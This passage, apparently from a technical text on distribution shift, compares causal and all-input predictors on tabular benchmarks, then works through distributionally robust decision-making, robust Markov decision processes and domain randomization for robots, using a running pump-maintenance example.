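Nastl and Hardt tested causal inputs on 16 prediction tasks, 14 of them from the TableShift benchmark. The tasks covered health, employment, education, benefits and voting. Each dataset came with natural domains, such as different groups of people, so the researchers could train models in some domains and test them in others.

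The study used existing research to sort the inputs for each task. Inputs counted as "causal" if they almost certainly influence the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences them. The "arguably causal" set added inputs that plausibly influence the outcome. For diabetes, education and former smoking counted as causal, obesity only as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as a consequence. Some of the causal sets were very small. For predicting deaths in hospital, only 5 of the 7,491 inputs counted as causal.

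Models given all inputs had the best accuracy, within statistical error, both in and out of domain in all 16 tasks. Models given the arguably causal inputs likewise beat those given only the narrower causal set in all 16. In 7 tasks, models with only causal inputs did little more than predict the most common outcome. Such a model can look stable because it had little accuracy to lose, which is why the causal model for hospital deaths had the smallest drop in accuracy between domains.

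Adding even consequences of the outcome to the causal inputs improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks that had such inputs. Used alone, these consequences predicted no better than a constant guess in domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out of domain. In the eight tasks with enough training domains to try them, IRM, V-REx and three other causal training methods never improved on standard models that used the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction selected no inputs in five of six tasks.

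Nastl and Hardt also checked whether the result depended on how they had sorted the inputs, by removing or adding one input at a time and by trying 500 random subsets per task. The main exception was a task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where out-of-domain accuracy improved without the input that recorded the skill being tested. That input is almost certainly a cause, so the exception does not favour causal inputs either.

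Later results from another research group suggest that using a broad range of inputs matters more than using all of them. *When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 conference slide deck by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, compares the same three sets of inputs. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and group DRO trains a model to minimize error on the group of data where its error is highest.

| Out-of-domain accuracy (%) | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
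|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The narrow causal set did worst with every method. The arguably causal set did slightly better than all inputs with three of the five methods. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of inputs, since XGBoost with only causal inputs beat IRM and V-REx with any set of inputs.

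### Why all inputs won

Nastl and Hardt suggest that the domains may differ mainly in how common each combination of inputs is. The best classifier for one domain would then also be the best for the others, and extra inputs help a model approximate it. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Liu, Wang and colleagues found that changes in how the outcome depended on the inputs caused most of the larger losses in performance in their tabular data. A classifier's decisions can still be the best ones after some of these changes, though, because the best decision for an input changes only if the probability of the outcome crosses the decision threshold.

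Hidden causes offer another explanation. If a plant's records omit that it pumps an abrasive fluid, the noise of its pumps may stand in for that missing cause of failure, even though noise does not itself cause failure. Reddy and colleagues show that adding such an input makes the relation between inputs and outcome more stable across environments, although the inputs themselves then vary more. The theoretical guarantee for causal inputs assumes that no direct cause is missing, so it does not apply here.

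Machlanski and colleagues replied to the 16-task study in 2025. In three of the datasets where using all inputs had the largest advantage, they found that many inputs labelled causal were among those whose relation to the outcome had changed most. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. For many of the inputs not labelled causal, the relation had barely changed. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that hidden variables distorted the relations, so the study did not test causal theory under the conditions the theory requires. In their own simulation, which has the same form as the gauge example, using all inputs worked better when s stayed at 1, and using only causal inputs worked better when s changed to −1.

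The reply explains the result well, but most of the result's practical implications still hold. Nastl and Hardt had already written that their findings contradict the idea that typical tabular data meet the theory's assumptions, not the theory itself. An engineer who wanted to use causal inputs would have to choose them in much the same way, from published research and expert judgement, and would make similar mistakes. The engineer also couldn't check in advance which relations will change, because that requires outcomes from the new setting. And a change in the relation between one input and the outcome is weak evidence that the input was mislabelled. For example, the relation between age and failure can differ between two plants because their loads differ, even if age and load both cause failure and the mechanism is the same.

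However, the 16 tasks all concern people and mostly involve moderate differences between groups. None resembles a case where a repair tilts a camera, or where the camera's position identified the task in the training set. Nastl and Hardt mention that other researchers have found signs that causal methods help on some image datasets and hospital records. Nastl and Hardt's result is good evidence about ordinary tabular data, but much weaker evidence about machines that face abrupt changes.

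### Tests from 2026

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) separates the value of knowing the right inputs from the difficulty of finding them, using 3,450 simulated tasks with 40 to 1,000 inputs each. The Markov boundary of an outcome consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once a model has these, no other input adds information about the outcome. Giving models the true boundary instead of all inputs cut the median error by 35% for ridge regression (a form of linear regression) and 24% for a neural network, but only 4% for XGBoost, which already ignores many useless inputs.

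The gain comes from having fewer quantities to estimate. For ordinary linear regression with n training cases, p inputs and noise variance σ², the extra error from estimation is

σ²p / (n − p − 1).

With 1,000 cases, the added error is about 2% of the noise variance for 20 inputs and 25% for 200. More data reduces this error but cannot make up for a missing necessary input. In simulations by Wan and colleagues, leaving out a boundary input also did more damage than adding a useless one.

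Estimating the boundary from data mostly removed the advantage. With 200 inputs, one discovery method improved ridge regression in 98.9% of tasks but improved TabPFN, a model already trained on millions of simulated tables, in only 37.4%. The discovery methods ran out of computing time on larger tables, where the true boundary would have helped most. Training and test data came from the same distribution, so these experiments do not measure robustness to shift. They do show that having many irrelevant columns and few rows is a reason to select inputs, even if the distribution will not change.

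Causal knowledge can also guide a model without limiting its inputs to causes. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal diagram to decide which new inputs to construct from existing ones. On US census data, its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance when the data shifted from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A comparison method that built inputs from correlations did worse than using the original inputs in two of the three shifts. The system didn't confine its models to causes, so its results are consistent with those of the 16 tasks.

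### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, although the tabular results might suggest that robustness requires no causal knowledge. The paper measures adaptation by regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and that of the best policy in the same setting.

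The shifts are "local interventions", which change a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing every pump's load or adding 10 degrees to every temperature. They also include mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random. For almost all tasks, if we know an agent's best policy under every such shift, we can reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the reward. If the policies are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Its error grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these shifts.

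An agent's choices can reveal a probability, as the pumps illustrate. The calculation below follows an example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). An agent predicts whether an unserviced pump will survive the year and earns 1 point for a correct prediction. If someone puts the pump under a heavy load, it has a 70% chance of surviving, so the agent predicts survival. If someone sabotages the pump so that it is sure to fail, the agent predicts failure.

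We now tell the agent that the heavy load applies with probability q and the sabotage with probability 1 − q. Predicting survival earns 0.7q points on average, and predicting failure earns 0.3q + (1 − q), which is 1 − 0.7q. The two are equal at q = 5/7, or about 71%. An observer who sees the agent change its prediction there can calculate the survival rate under the heavy load as 1 / (2 × 5/7) = 0.7. With a light load, the agent would change its prediction at about 53%, which gives a survival rate of 0.95. Because someone set the load in both cases, the observer can conclude from the different switching points that load has a causal effect on failure.

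The proof makes strong assumptions. The agent must do well under interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe. The best decision must depend on the setting, because otherwise one fixed rule could be robust without knowledge. The observer must know the reward function. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent learns which shift has occurred, but this strengthens their conclusion, because adapting to an unknown shift is harder. It is more limiting to assume that the decision does not affect the outcome through the environment. Forecasting a pump's failure satisfies this assumption, but deciding to service the pump does not.

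Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025) removes that last assumption by covering agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as an industrial robot that moves objects. The procedure in the earlier workshop version still requires prior knowledge of which variables exist, which ones the decision affects directly, and how it affects them. For the pumps, somebody would have to supply the effect of service on vibration before the procedure could recover how vibration leads to failure. That version also requires perfectly optimal policies. Their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), describes the extension to nearly optimal ones as work in progress.

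These theorems do not conflict with the tabular results. First, the tabular models were not robust in the sense the theorems require. They faced a handful of natural shifts, often lost accuracy, and were only better than the alternatives. Second, an agent with a causal model can also use non-causal inputs. When a shift is known, the best response is to keep the unstable input and change how to use it. A doctor diagnoses a disease from its symptoms, which are effects, and can allow for a treatment that masks some of them. In the gauge example, an agent that knew s would predict x + s·r and have an error of 1 in every plant. At s = −1, the fixed model with both inputs has an error of 5, and the one with x alone has an error of 2.

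The theorems also do not provide a training method. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its data do not determine. If the records contain only load and temperature from one plant, the agent usually cannot tell from their joint distribution which causes the other, and longer training will not help.

### When to restrict the inputs

For ordinary tabular predictions with moderate shifts, the evidence supports starting with all the inputs that will be available when the rule is used. An engineer should then look for specific reasons to remove some of them.

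The clearest reason to leave out a non-causal input is that deployment will change its relation to the outcome. For example, recent visits by engineers stop being a sign of trouble once the new rule decides where the engineers go. A planned change, such as a new type of gauge or a move to a hotter climate, can have the same effect. An input that is harmless in a census table may also be dangerous in a robot if a small repair can reverse how that input relates to the outcome.

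If the engineer has no definite reason to expect s to change or stay the same, they can weigh the chance of a change against the harm it would do. Suppose s will be either 1 or −1 in the next plant. The model with x alone has an error of 2 in both cases. The model with both inputs has an error of 1 if s is 1 and 5 if s is −1, so its expected error is lower as long as the chance of a reversal is below 25%. If an error of 5 could injure someone, the model with x alone may be the better choice even if the chance of a reversal is only 1%.

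Data from several plants allow a more direct comparison. The engineer leaves out one plant, trains a full and a restricted model on the others, tests both on the plant left out, and repeats this for each plant. This tests the models only against changes like those already seen between the plants. If the full model predicts better at every plant, but the relationship between one suspect input and the outcome could plausibly reverse, reducing that input's weight or measuring the hidden variable behind it may be better than discarding it.

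Estimating the effect of an action requires a separate choice of inputs. An ordinary adjustment for confounding has to include a confounder such as load, even if the relation between load and failure varies between plants, and exclude results of the action, such as vibration after service, however well they predict failure.

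## Optimising decisions for the worst plausible shift

Leaving out an unstable input is one way to guard against a shift. Another is to keep the inputs, state which conditions the system might meet, and choose the decision rule that does best in the worst of them. This is distributionally robust optimisation. It selects the rule π with the highest value of

min E_Q[Y(π(X))],

where the minimum is over every distribution Q in the uncertainty set. In this section, Y is a reward, so for the pumps it is the cost with a minus sign.

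### The pump decision under two sets

Suppose the company needs one rule for a new plant and knows only that between 20% and 60% of the plant's pumps carry a heavy load. All three rules cost most when 60% do, so the company compares their costs at 60%. It then learns that the plant may get poor seals, in which case up to 26% of heavily loaded pumps would fail after service instead of 12%.

| Worst-case cost per pump per year (thousand dollars) | Service none | Service all | Service only heavily loaded |
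|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy share from 20% to 60% | 20.0 | 14.8 | 12.8 |
| The same, and possibly poor seals | 20.0 | 23.2 | 21.2 |

Servicing only the heavily loaded pumps is best under the first set, while servicing none is best under the second. The two rows use the same plant 1 data and differ only in what the engineers think could happen. The decision switches when the highest plausible failure rate after service passes 24%, because service then prevents fewer than the 6 failures per 100 pumps needed to cover its cost.

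### Three ways to define the set

Listing a range for each quantity works when there are only two or three. With dozens of sensor readings, researchers usually define the set of plausible shifts by distance from the training distribution or by known groups in the data.

The most common distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution Q and a training distribution P, it is the average under Q of log(Q/P), using natural logarithms. It is 0 when the two are the same. Moving from a heavy share of 20% to one of 60% gives

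0.6 × log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) = 0.382.

A KL set contains every distribution whose divergence from P is at most a chosen radius ρ. If a group makes up a fraction s of the training data, a population consisting only of that group has a divergence of log(1/s) from P. A radius of about 0.69 therefore includes populations consisting only of any half of the training data, and a radius of about 2.3 includes those consisting only of any tenth.

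A KL set excludes conditions outside the training support, so no radius would cover a load that plant 1 never used. A set defined by Wasserstein distance can cover one. This distance measures how far cases must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If load is a percentage of rated capacity, a radius of 5 points allows every pump to run 5 points higher, or a tenth of them to run 50 points higher. If each extra point raises a pump's expected cost by at most $400, the worst-case average cost can rise by at most $2,000. But nobody has observed what pumps cost at the new loads, so the $400 is an assumption. The engineer also has to decide how many degrees of temperature count as one point of load.

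With known groups, the set contains every mixture of them, and the worst mixture is the worst single group. For the pumps, the worst-case cost is $30,000 with no service and $18,000 with either of the other rules. Those two rules tie because both service the heavily loaded pumps, which are the worst group under either rule. The criterion does not count the $5,000 wasted on servicing each lightly loaded pump.

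### Calculating the worst case under a KL limit

A KL set contains infinitely many distributions, but finding the worst one requires a search over only a single number. The worst-case mean reward is

max over λ ≥ 0 of −λ log E[exp(−Y/λ)] − λρ,

where the average E is over the training distribution, and the value at λ = 0 is the lowest possible reward. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, use this formula to evaluate and learn decision rules. The worst distribution multiplies the weight of each training case by a number proportional to exp(−Y/λ), so bad outcomes count for more and good ones for less.

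At plant 1 with no service, 10% of pumps fail, at a cost of 100 thousand dollars each. With ρ = 0.382, the maximum is at λ ≈ 51. Each failed pump is then weighted by 4.4 and each surviving pump by 0.62, which raises the failure rate to 43.8% and the average cost to 43.8 thousand dollars. The worst-case cost is 40.2 thousand for servicing every pump and 37.8 thousand for servicing only the heavily loaded ones.

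These figures are far too pessimistic if only load can change. Even if every pump were heavily loaded and unserviced, the failure rate would be 30%. The radius was just large enough to allow 60% of pumps to be heavily loaded, but the set also contains distributions in which pumps of either kind fail much more often than before.

### Judging a rule from another rule's records

The calculation so far assumes that we know how each rule would perform in plant 1. Usually the company has only records of what happened under its engineers' past choices. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a new rule would perform.

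Inverse propensity weighting uses only the cases where the old decision matches the new rule's, and divides each by the probability of that decision. For n recorded cases, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ 1{π(Xᵢ) = Aᵢ} Yᵢ / π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ),

where π₀ is the old rule and 1{…} is 1 if the two decisions match and 0 otherwise. Plant 1's engineers serviced 90% of the 200 heavily loaded pumps and 10% of the other 800. To evaluate a rule of servicing none, the analyst gives the 20 unserviced heavily loaded pumps a weight of 10 and the 720 unserviced lightly loaded ones a weight of 1.11. The estimated cost is (20 × 10 × 30 + 720 × 1.11 × 5) / 1,000 = 10 thousand dollars per pump, which is correct. But just 20 pumps contribute 60% of it, and one more failure among them would raise the estimate to 11 thousand.

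An outcome model avoids the large weights but can be biased. A model that ignored load would predict a cost of 5.7 thousand dollars for any unserviced pump, because most unserviced pumps on record were lightly loaded. Doubly robust estimation corrects this bias as it did in the earlier transport calculation. The model's prediction is 24.3 thousand too low for the heavily loaded pumps and 0.7 thousand too high for the others, so the correction is 0.2 × 24.3 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 4.3 thousand, which brings the estimate to 10 thousand.

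Both methods estimate performance in the old plant. To get a worst-case estimate, Blanchet and colleagues replace Yᵢ in the weighted average with exp(−Yᵢ/λ), divide by the average weight to make the result more stable, and search for the best λ. The weight must multiply the exponential; they point out that another published estimator puts it inside the exponent and so does not converge to the right answer as the data grow. The error of Blanchet and colleagues' estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided the old rule gave every action some minimum probability in every situation.

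*Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that only the mix of inputs and actions changes. Its outcome model relies on a default prediction, chosen in advance, where the new rule leads to cases that are rare in the records. The method beat the standard methods in more than 90% of tests where only the rule changed, and in 72% of tests where the mix of inputs changed too. The choice of default matters most for cases with the fewest records, where there is too little data to check it.

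### Tests on simulated rewards and on voters

Blanchet and colleagues learn a robust rule by alternating between finding the best rule for the current λ and finding the best λ for that rule. This procedure may find only a local optimum.

Their simulations show what this kind of caution favours. When the rewards of an action are normally distributed with variance σ², the robust rule picks the action with the highest value of

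average reward − σ²/(2λ).

The robust rule avoids actions with unpredictable results, because a KL set includes distributions that give more weight to bad outcomes, which can greatly lower the worst-case value of those actions. In one simulation with a radius of 0.2, the robust rule had a worst-case value of 0.100 after training on 500 cases, compared with 0.085 for an ordinary rule. With 2,500 cases, the values were 0.117 and 0.114. The advantage shrank with more data, which suggests that part of it came from less overfitting.

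The test on real data used 180,002 voters in Michigan. Before a 2006 primary election, researchers had randomly assigned each voter to receive one of four letters or no letter. The letters ranged from a reminder of civic duty to a threat to tell the neighbours who had voted. The reward was 1 if the person voted and 0 if not, minus a deduction of 0.30 to 0.38 that was larger for letters with more social pressure. For each of the 101 cities, Blanchet and colleagues trained small decision trees on the other 100 and tested them on that city.

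| Radius used in training | Standard deviation across cities | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary tree) | 0.099 | −0.110 | −0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | −0.101 | −0.049 |
| 0.2 | 0.090 | −0.079 | −0.052 |
| 0.3 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.041 |
| 0.4 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.043 |

The robust trees did better in the worst cities, and their average reward was similar to the ordinary tree's 0.039. With a radius of 0.4, one of the trees assigned letters to almost nobody.

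Some of the improvement may come from how the test scored the trees. It scored each city by inverse propensity weighting, which uses only the voters who happened to receive the action the tree chose. In the data, 56% of voters received no letter, and each type of letter went to only 11%. A tree that seldom sends letters therefore gets less noisy scores, and its lowest scores would look better even if it performed no better in any city. The results are consistent with a benefit from robustness, but they don't show how large it is.

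### Restricting the set to what can change

The KL divergence between two joint distributions is the sum of the divergence between their input distributions and the average divergence between their outcome distributions at a given input. A joint KL set allows any division of the radius between the two. An engineer who can already count the heavily loaded pumps in the new plant has little reason to guard against other mixes of pump loads.

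*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* keeps the distribution of inputs fixed and allows only conditional shift, in which the outcome distribution at each input may differ from the old one by a KL divergence of at most ρ. The best λ then depends on the input, so the method must estimate a function instead of one number. It also estimates the probability that the old rule chose each action, and corrects the result with a doubly robust step. It fits one such function per action so that it doesn't have to fit a new one for every candidate rule.

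With 19,500 simulated cases and a radius of 0.1, the resulting rule had a worst-case value of 0.168, compared with 0.062 for the method of Blanchet and colleagues. This comparison favours the new method because it maximises that same score. When the researchers altered the rewards at random in 100 test sets and took the lowest average, the gap was smaller, with 0.217 for the new method and 0.202 for the other. The new method also did better on French data about whether job seekers should receive counselling from a public or a private agency.

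Even this set does not describe poor seals, which would affect only serviced pumps. A radius of 0.073 is just enough to raise the failure rate of heavily loaded pumps from 12% to 26% with service, but it also allows a rise from 30% to 48% without service. In the worst case, a heavily loaded pump then costs $32,000 with service and $48,000 without it, so service still looks worthwhile. If only the seals can get worse, the worst-case cost is still $32,000 with service but only $30,000 without it, so skipping service is cheaper.

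An engineer who knows which mechanism can change should therefore build that knowledge into the set. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) does this with a selection diagram, letting only the variables marked with an S arrow change, and only by a limited amount. The diagram excludes implausible changes to everything else, and the limit excludes arbitrarily large changes to the marked variables, such as a shift to a plant where every pump carries a heavy load.

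The pump company's first set is close to an example from Singh and colleagues. If the share of any kind of pump can at most triple and everything else stays fixed, the heavy share can rise from 20% to at most 60%. To evaluate a new rule, Singh and colleagues first weight the data to correct for the old rule's choices, then find the worst permitted mix. Their method allows changes only in variables that have no causes in the diagram, so it could handle load but not seals that affect failure after service.

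Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models*, also allow changes in how variables respond to their causes. Their method has four steps:

1. Learn a causal diagram from the data and background knowledge.
2. Test which variables depend differently on their causes in different parts of the data.
3. Fit an equation for each such variable in each part, and use the lowest and highest coefficients as limits.
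4. Search within those limits for the combination with the lowest average reward.

On simulated data with large shifts, this method came close to the true worst case. When the researchers supplied a wrong diagram, it was less accurate but still better than the alternatives. The KL method's estimates averaged −86 for a reward that should lie between 0 and 1. Its radius was as large as 2.25, which lets the worst 11% of cases become the whole population, so a very low estimate was inevitable. But a correctly calculated KL worst case cannot fall below the lowest reward in the data, so the −86 probably also reflects a failed search for λ. On the voting data, where the radius was at most 0.13, the KL estimate was a more sensible 0.10.

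The simulation suited the causal method because Avery and colleagues made the shifts in the test data no larger than those in the training data. Limits based on past variation would not cover a supplier whose seals were worse than any the company had used.

### Decisions in sequence

When each decision affects the next situation, as for a robot, a small change in the dynamics can matter many times over. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The value v(s) of a state is the total future reward under the best rule, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

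v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

The robust version replaces the single transition distribution P with the worst one in a set U(s, a):

v(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

A computer can solve either equation by starting with any guess for v and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

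For example, suppose a sound pump costs 5 thousand dollars a year and a worn one 30 thousand. An overhaul costs 100 thousand and immediately restores a worn pump to sound condition. With γ = 0.9, never overhauling a worn pump costs 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300 thousand in total. Overhauling whenever the pump is worn costs 240 thousand if 10% of sound pumps wear out each year and 420 thousand if 30% do, so it is the better choice only when the rate is below about 17%. A company that considers any rate from 10% to 30% plausible would therefore leave worn pumps alone under the robust equation.

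The robust equation requires a rectangular set, in which the worst case for each state and action can occur regardless of what happens in the others. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also describes a looser type, in which the transitions for different actions in the same state can be linked but those in different states cannot. The robust equation then needs a small change, and the best rule may have to choose between actions at random. In one example with two actions, it takes one with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%, and the other the rest of the time.

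Rectangular sets can be too pessimistic when one cause affects several states. Suppose a mobile pump alternates between an outdoor site and an indoor one. In a cold year, its failure rate is 20% outdoors and 10% indoors, and in a hot year the rates are reversed. Its average failure rate is therefore 15% in either kind of year. A rectangular set would combine the cold-year outdoor rate with the hot-year indoor rate, giving a worst-case average of 20%.

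Keeping such links in the set makes the problem much harder. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the repeated calculation above no longer works for sets with these links. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst case for one fixed rule can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The best rule may also need memory. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the decision-maker doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, the best rule without memory is to choose at random every time, which guarantees a value of about 2.4. Trying one action and remembering the result guarantees about 4.3. Similarly, a company unsure which of two suppliers sells the good seals could try one and switch if necessary, instead of always planning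 for bad seals.

### Choosing the size of the set

The set can come from the statistical uncertainty in the old data. If 6 of 20 unserviced pumps fail, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 12% to 54%. According to Grand-Clément, if the set contains the true transition probabilities with 95% probability, the chosen rule does at least as well as its calculated worst case with at least that probability. This guarantee covers only errors in estimating the old plant's probabilities, not differences between the old plant and the new one.

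Past differences between settings are a better guide to how large a shift to plan for. For the voting data, Blanchet and colleagues split the cities at random 100 times and each time estimated the KL divergence between 20% of the cities and the rest. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2. A company with several plants could compare them in the same way, though the result would be a poor guide to a plant unlike any of the others.

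Blanchet and colleagues also suggest treating caution as insurance. The company calculates the best worst-case value for each of several radii, decides how much value it is willing to give up, and picks the largest radius that stays within that limit. They describe this choice as more managerial than scientific. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* lists the choice of radius as a limitation of its method and similar ones.

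Guarding against the worst case can cost more than it saves. If 60% of pumps are heavily loaded, a company that stops all service to guard against poor seals saves $1,200 per pump if the seals are poor, but loses $7,200 if they are good. On average, stopping service pays only if the chance of poor seals is above 86%. The company could instead minimise its largest regret, where regret is the gap between its cost and the cost of the best rule for the conditions that actually occur. It would then service only the heavily loaded pumps, a rule with a largest regret of $1,200 per pump. Blanchet and colleagues set this criterion aside for their learning problem because the regret doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow. That is a drawback for a statistical theory but matters less to a company choosing between three rules.

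Defenders of worst-case methods answer the charge of over-caution by pointing out that training for the average also assumes an uncertainty set, which contains only the old distribution. Stating a worst case at least lets others dispute it, though some sets are easier to dispute than others. A maintenance engineer has no way to judge whether a KL radius of 0.2 is reasonable, but can ask the supplier whether 26% of pumps could really fail with the new seals. If the supplier says the rate will stay below 24%, the company should go back to servicing the heavily loaded pumps.

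## Training control policies across varied conditions

A robot's behaviour depends on friction, weight, motor delays, lighting and many other factors, so its developer can rarely calculate the worst case exactly. A common alternative is domain randomization, which means training the policy in a simulator while varying the simulator's settings. A policy that works in thousands of simulated versions of the world may also work in the real one.

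Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings, p(ξ) for the distribution from which the developer draws them, and J(π, ξ) for the total reward of policy π under those settings. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average reward,

E_{ξ∼p}[J(π, ξ)],

whereas a robust Markov decision process maximises the worst case.

### The training loop

The developer repeats five steps:

1. Choose which settings to vary and over what ranges.
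2. Draw a value for each setting at random and run the simulated task with those values.
3. Update the policy from the result, and repeat from step 2 many times.
4. Test the trained policy on hardware.
5. Adjust the simulator or the ranges in light of what went wrong, and retrain.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, recommend first making the simulator as accurate as possible, so that variation has to cover only the remaining differences between simulation and reality. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the researchers measured the real camera's position with printed markers, then varied the simulated camera's position only slightly around the measured value. They varied appearance much more, with 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures.

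Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained controllers for a motorised cart that has to swing a hanging pendulum upright. Their first controller succeeded in the single fixed, noise-free simulator where they trained it. On the real cart, it switched the motor voltage so violently that a plastic wheel broke in under two seconds. They then added a filter to smooth the voltage and tried varying different sets of parameters.

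Only one of the resulting controllers, trained with variations of up to 5% in three motor properties, worked on the real cart. Four other controllers had trained with variations of up to 10% in either four parameters or every parameter. Three of these four had succeeded in all 100 noise-free simulated runs, but all four failed on the real cart, as did the controllers trained without variation. The controllers differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the wider ranges caused the failures. Xu and Tran describe their evidence as limited.

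### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose the delivery robot must choose one speed, up to 2 metres per second, without knowing how slippery the pavement is. It earns 1 point for each metre per second of speed and loses 10 points if it can't stop within 1 metre. The simulator draws the robot's deceleration uniformly from a range. With these rewards, the best policy is to travel at the highest speed that is safe at the lowest deceleration in the range. The last column shows what happens on a real pavement where the robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared.

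| Simulated deceleration (m/s²) | Learned speed (m/s) | Real stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 2.0 | 1.33 (too far) |
| 1 to 3 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 to 3 | 0.6 | 0.13 |

Training on the narrow range produces an unsafe robot, and the widest range produces one that takes more than twice as long as necessary on every delivery.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that including a condition's true value in the training range helps little if the simulator almost never draws values near it. Suppose 99% of simulated trips are on dry pavement, where the robot brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and 1% are on wet pavement, where it brakes at 1. Travelling at 2 metres per second scores an average of 1.9 points, while the safe speed of 1.4 metres per second scores 1.4 points. The robot therefore learns to go too fast for wet pavement. The safe speed scores higher only if more than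 about 6% of simulated trips are wet, so the developer may need to simulate wet pavement more often than it occurs in practice.

Racing drones show the same trade-off on hardware. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured the physical properties of a small drone, then trained controllers in simulators that varied each property by up to a set percentage. They trained another controller on ranges wide enough to cover both this drone and a larger one. The figures are averages over three 12-second flights through a course of gates, and over simulated copies of those flights.

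| Variation in training | Reward in simulation | Reward in flight | Gates passed in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 59.7 | 38.7 |
| 20% | 69.7 | 55.6 | 35.3 |
| 30% | 60.6 | 53.6 | 37.0 |
| Both drones | 69.8 | 49.3 | 31.0 |

The controller with the best simulated score failed in real flight. The controller trained for both drones was the slowest of those that worked, but it also flew the larger drone, which has about twice the thrust-to-weight ratio of the smaller one. In simulation, controllers trained for only one drone crashed on the other at least 99.8% of the time. An external camera system tracked each drone's position, so the real flights tested changes in dynamics but not changes in what a drone's own cameras would see.

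The best range of training conditions can be wider than the range a policy meets in use. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot arm had to put a banana on a plate, with the objects placed within a 10-centimetre window. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 30% of trials after training on a window of that size, 50% with a 20-centimetre window and 40% with a 30-centimetre one. Each figure comes from only ten trials, and training on the wider windows also used more demonstrations, so the width may not explain all of the gain.

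Sampling each setting independently can also produce impossible combinations, such as a much heavier object that is no harder to turn. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that training on such combinations can lead a policy to ignore differences that matter.

### Fitted ranges, adversaries and adaptive policies

Uniform randomization draws each setting evenly from a range chosen by hand. Automatic domain randomization starts from measured values and widens a range when the policy performs well enough at the edges of that range. The automatic method reduces manual tuning and lets the policy start with easier conditions.

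Offline domain randomization fits the distribution to data already recorded on the real system. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, describe a version that chooses the distribution p with the highest value of

Σ log E_{ξ∼p}[P_ξ(s′ | s, a)],

where the sum is over the recorded steps and P_ξ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of the recorded next state in a simulator with settings ξ. Settings that make the real records likely therefore get more weight. They note that earlier experiments found better transfer with fitted distributions than with uniform ranges set by hand. But if the delivery robot's records all come from a dry summer, the fitted range will be narrow and the robot will drive too fast in the first rain.

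In adversarial training, a second policy learns to apply disturbances that make the controller fail, while the controller learns to withstand them. This can find harmful combinations of settings that random sampling would almost never produce. If ten settings vary independently, the chance of drawing all of them from their worst tenth is one in ten billion. But the developer has to limit the adversary. If it can set the robot's deceleration between 1 and 3 metres per second squared, it will learn to choose 1, and the robot will learn to travel at 1.4 metres per second. If the adversary can lower the deceleration to 0.2, the robot will learn to move very slowly even on dry pavement.

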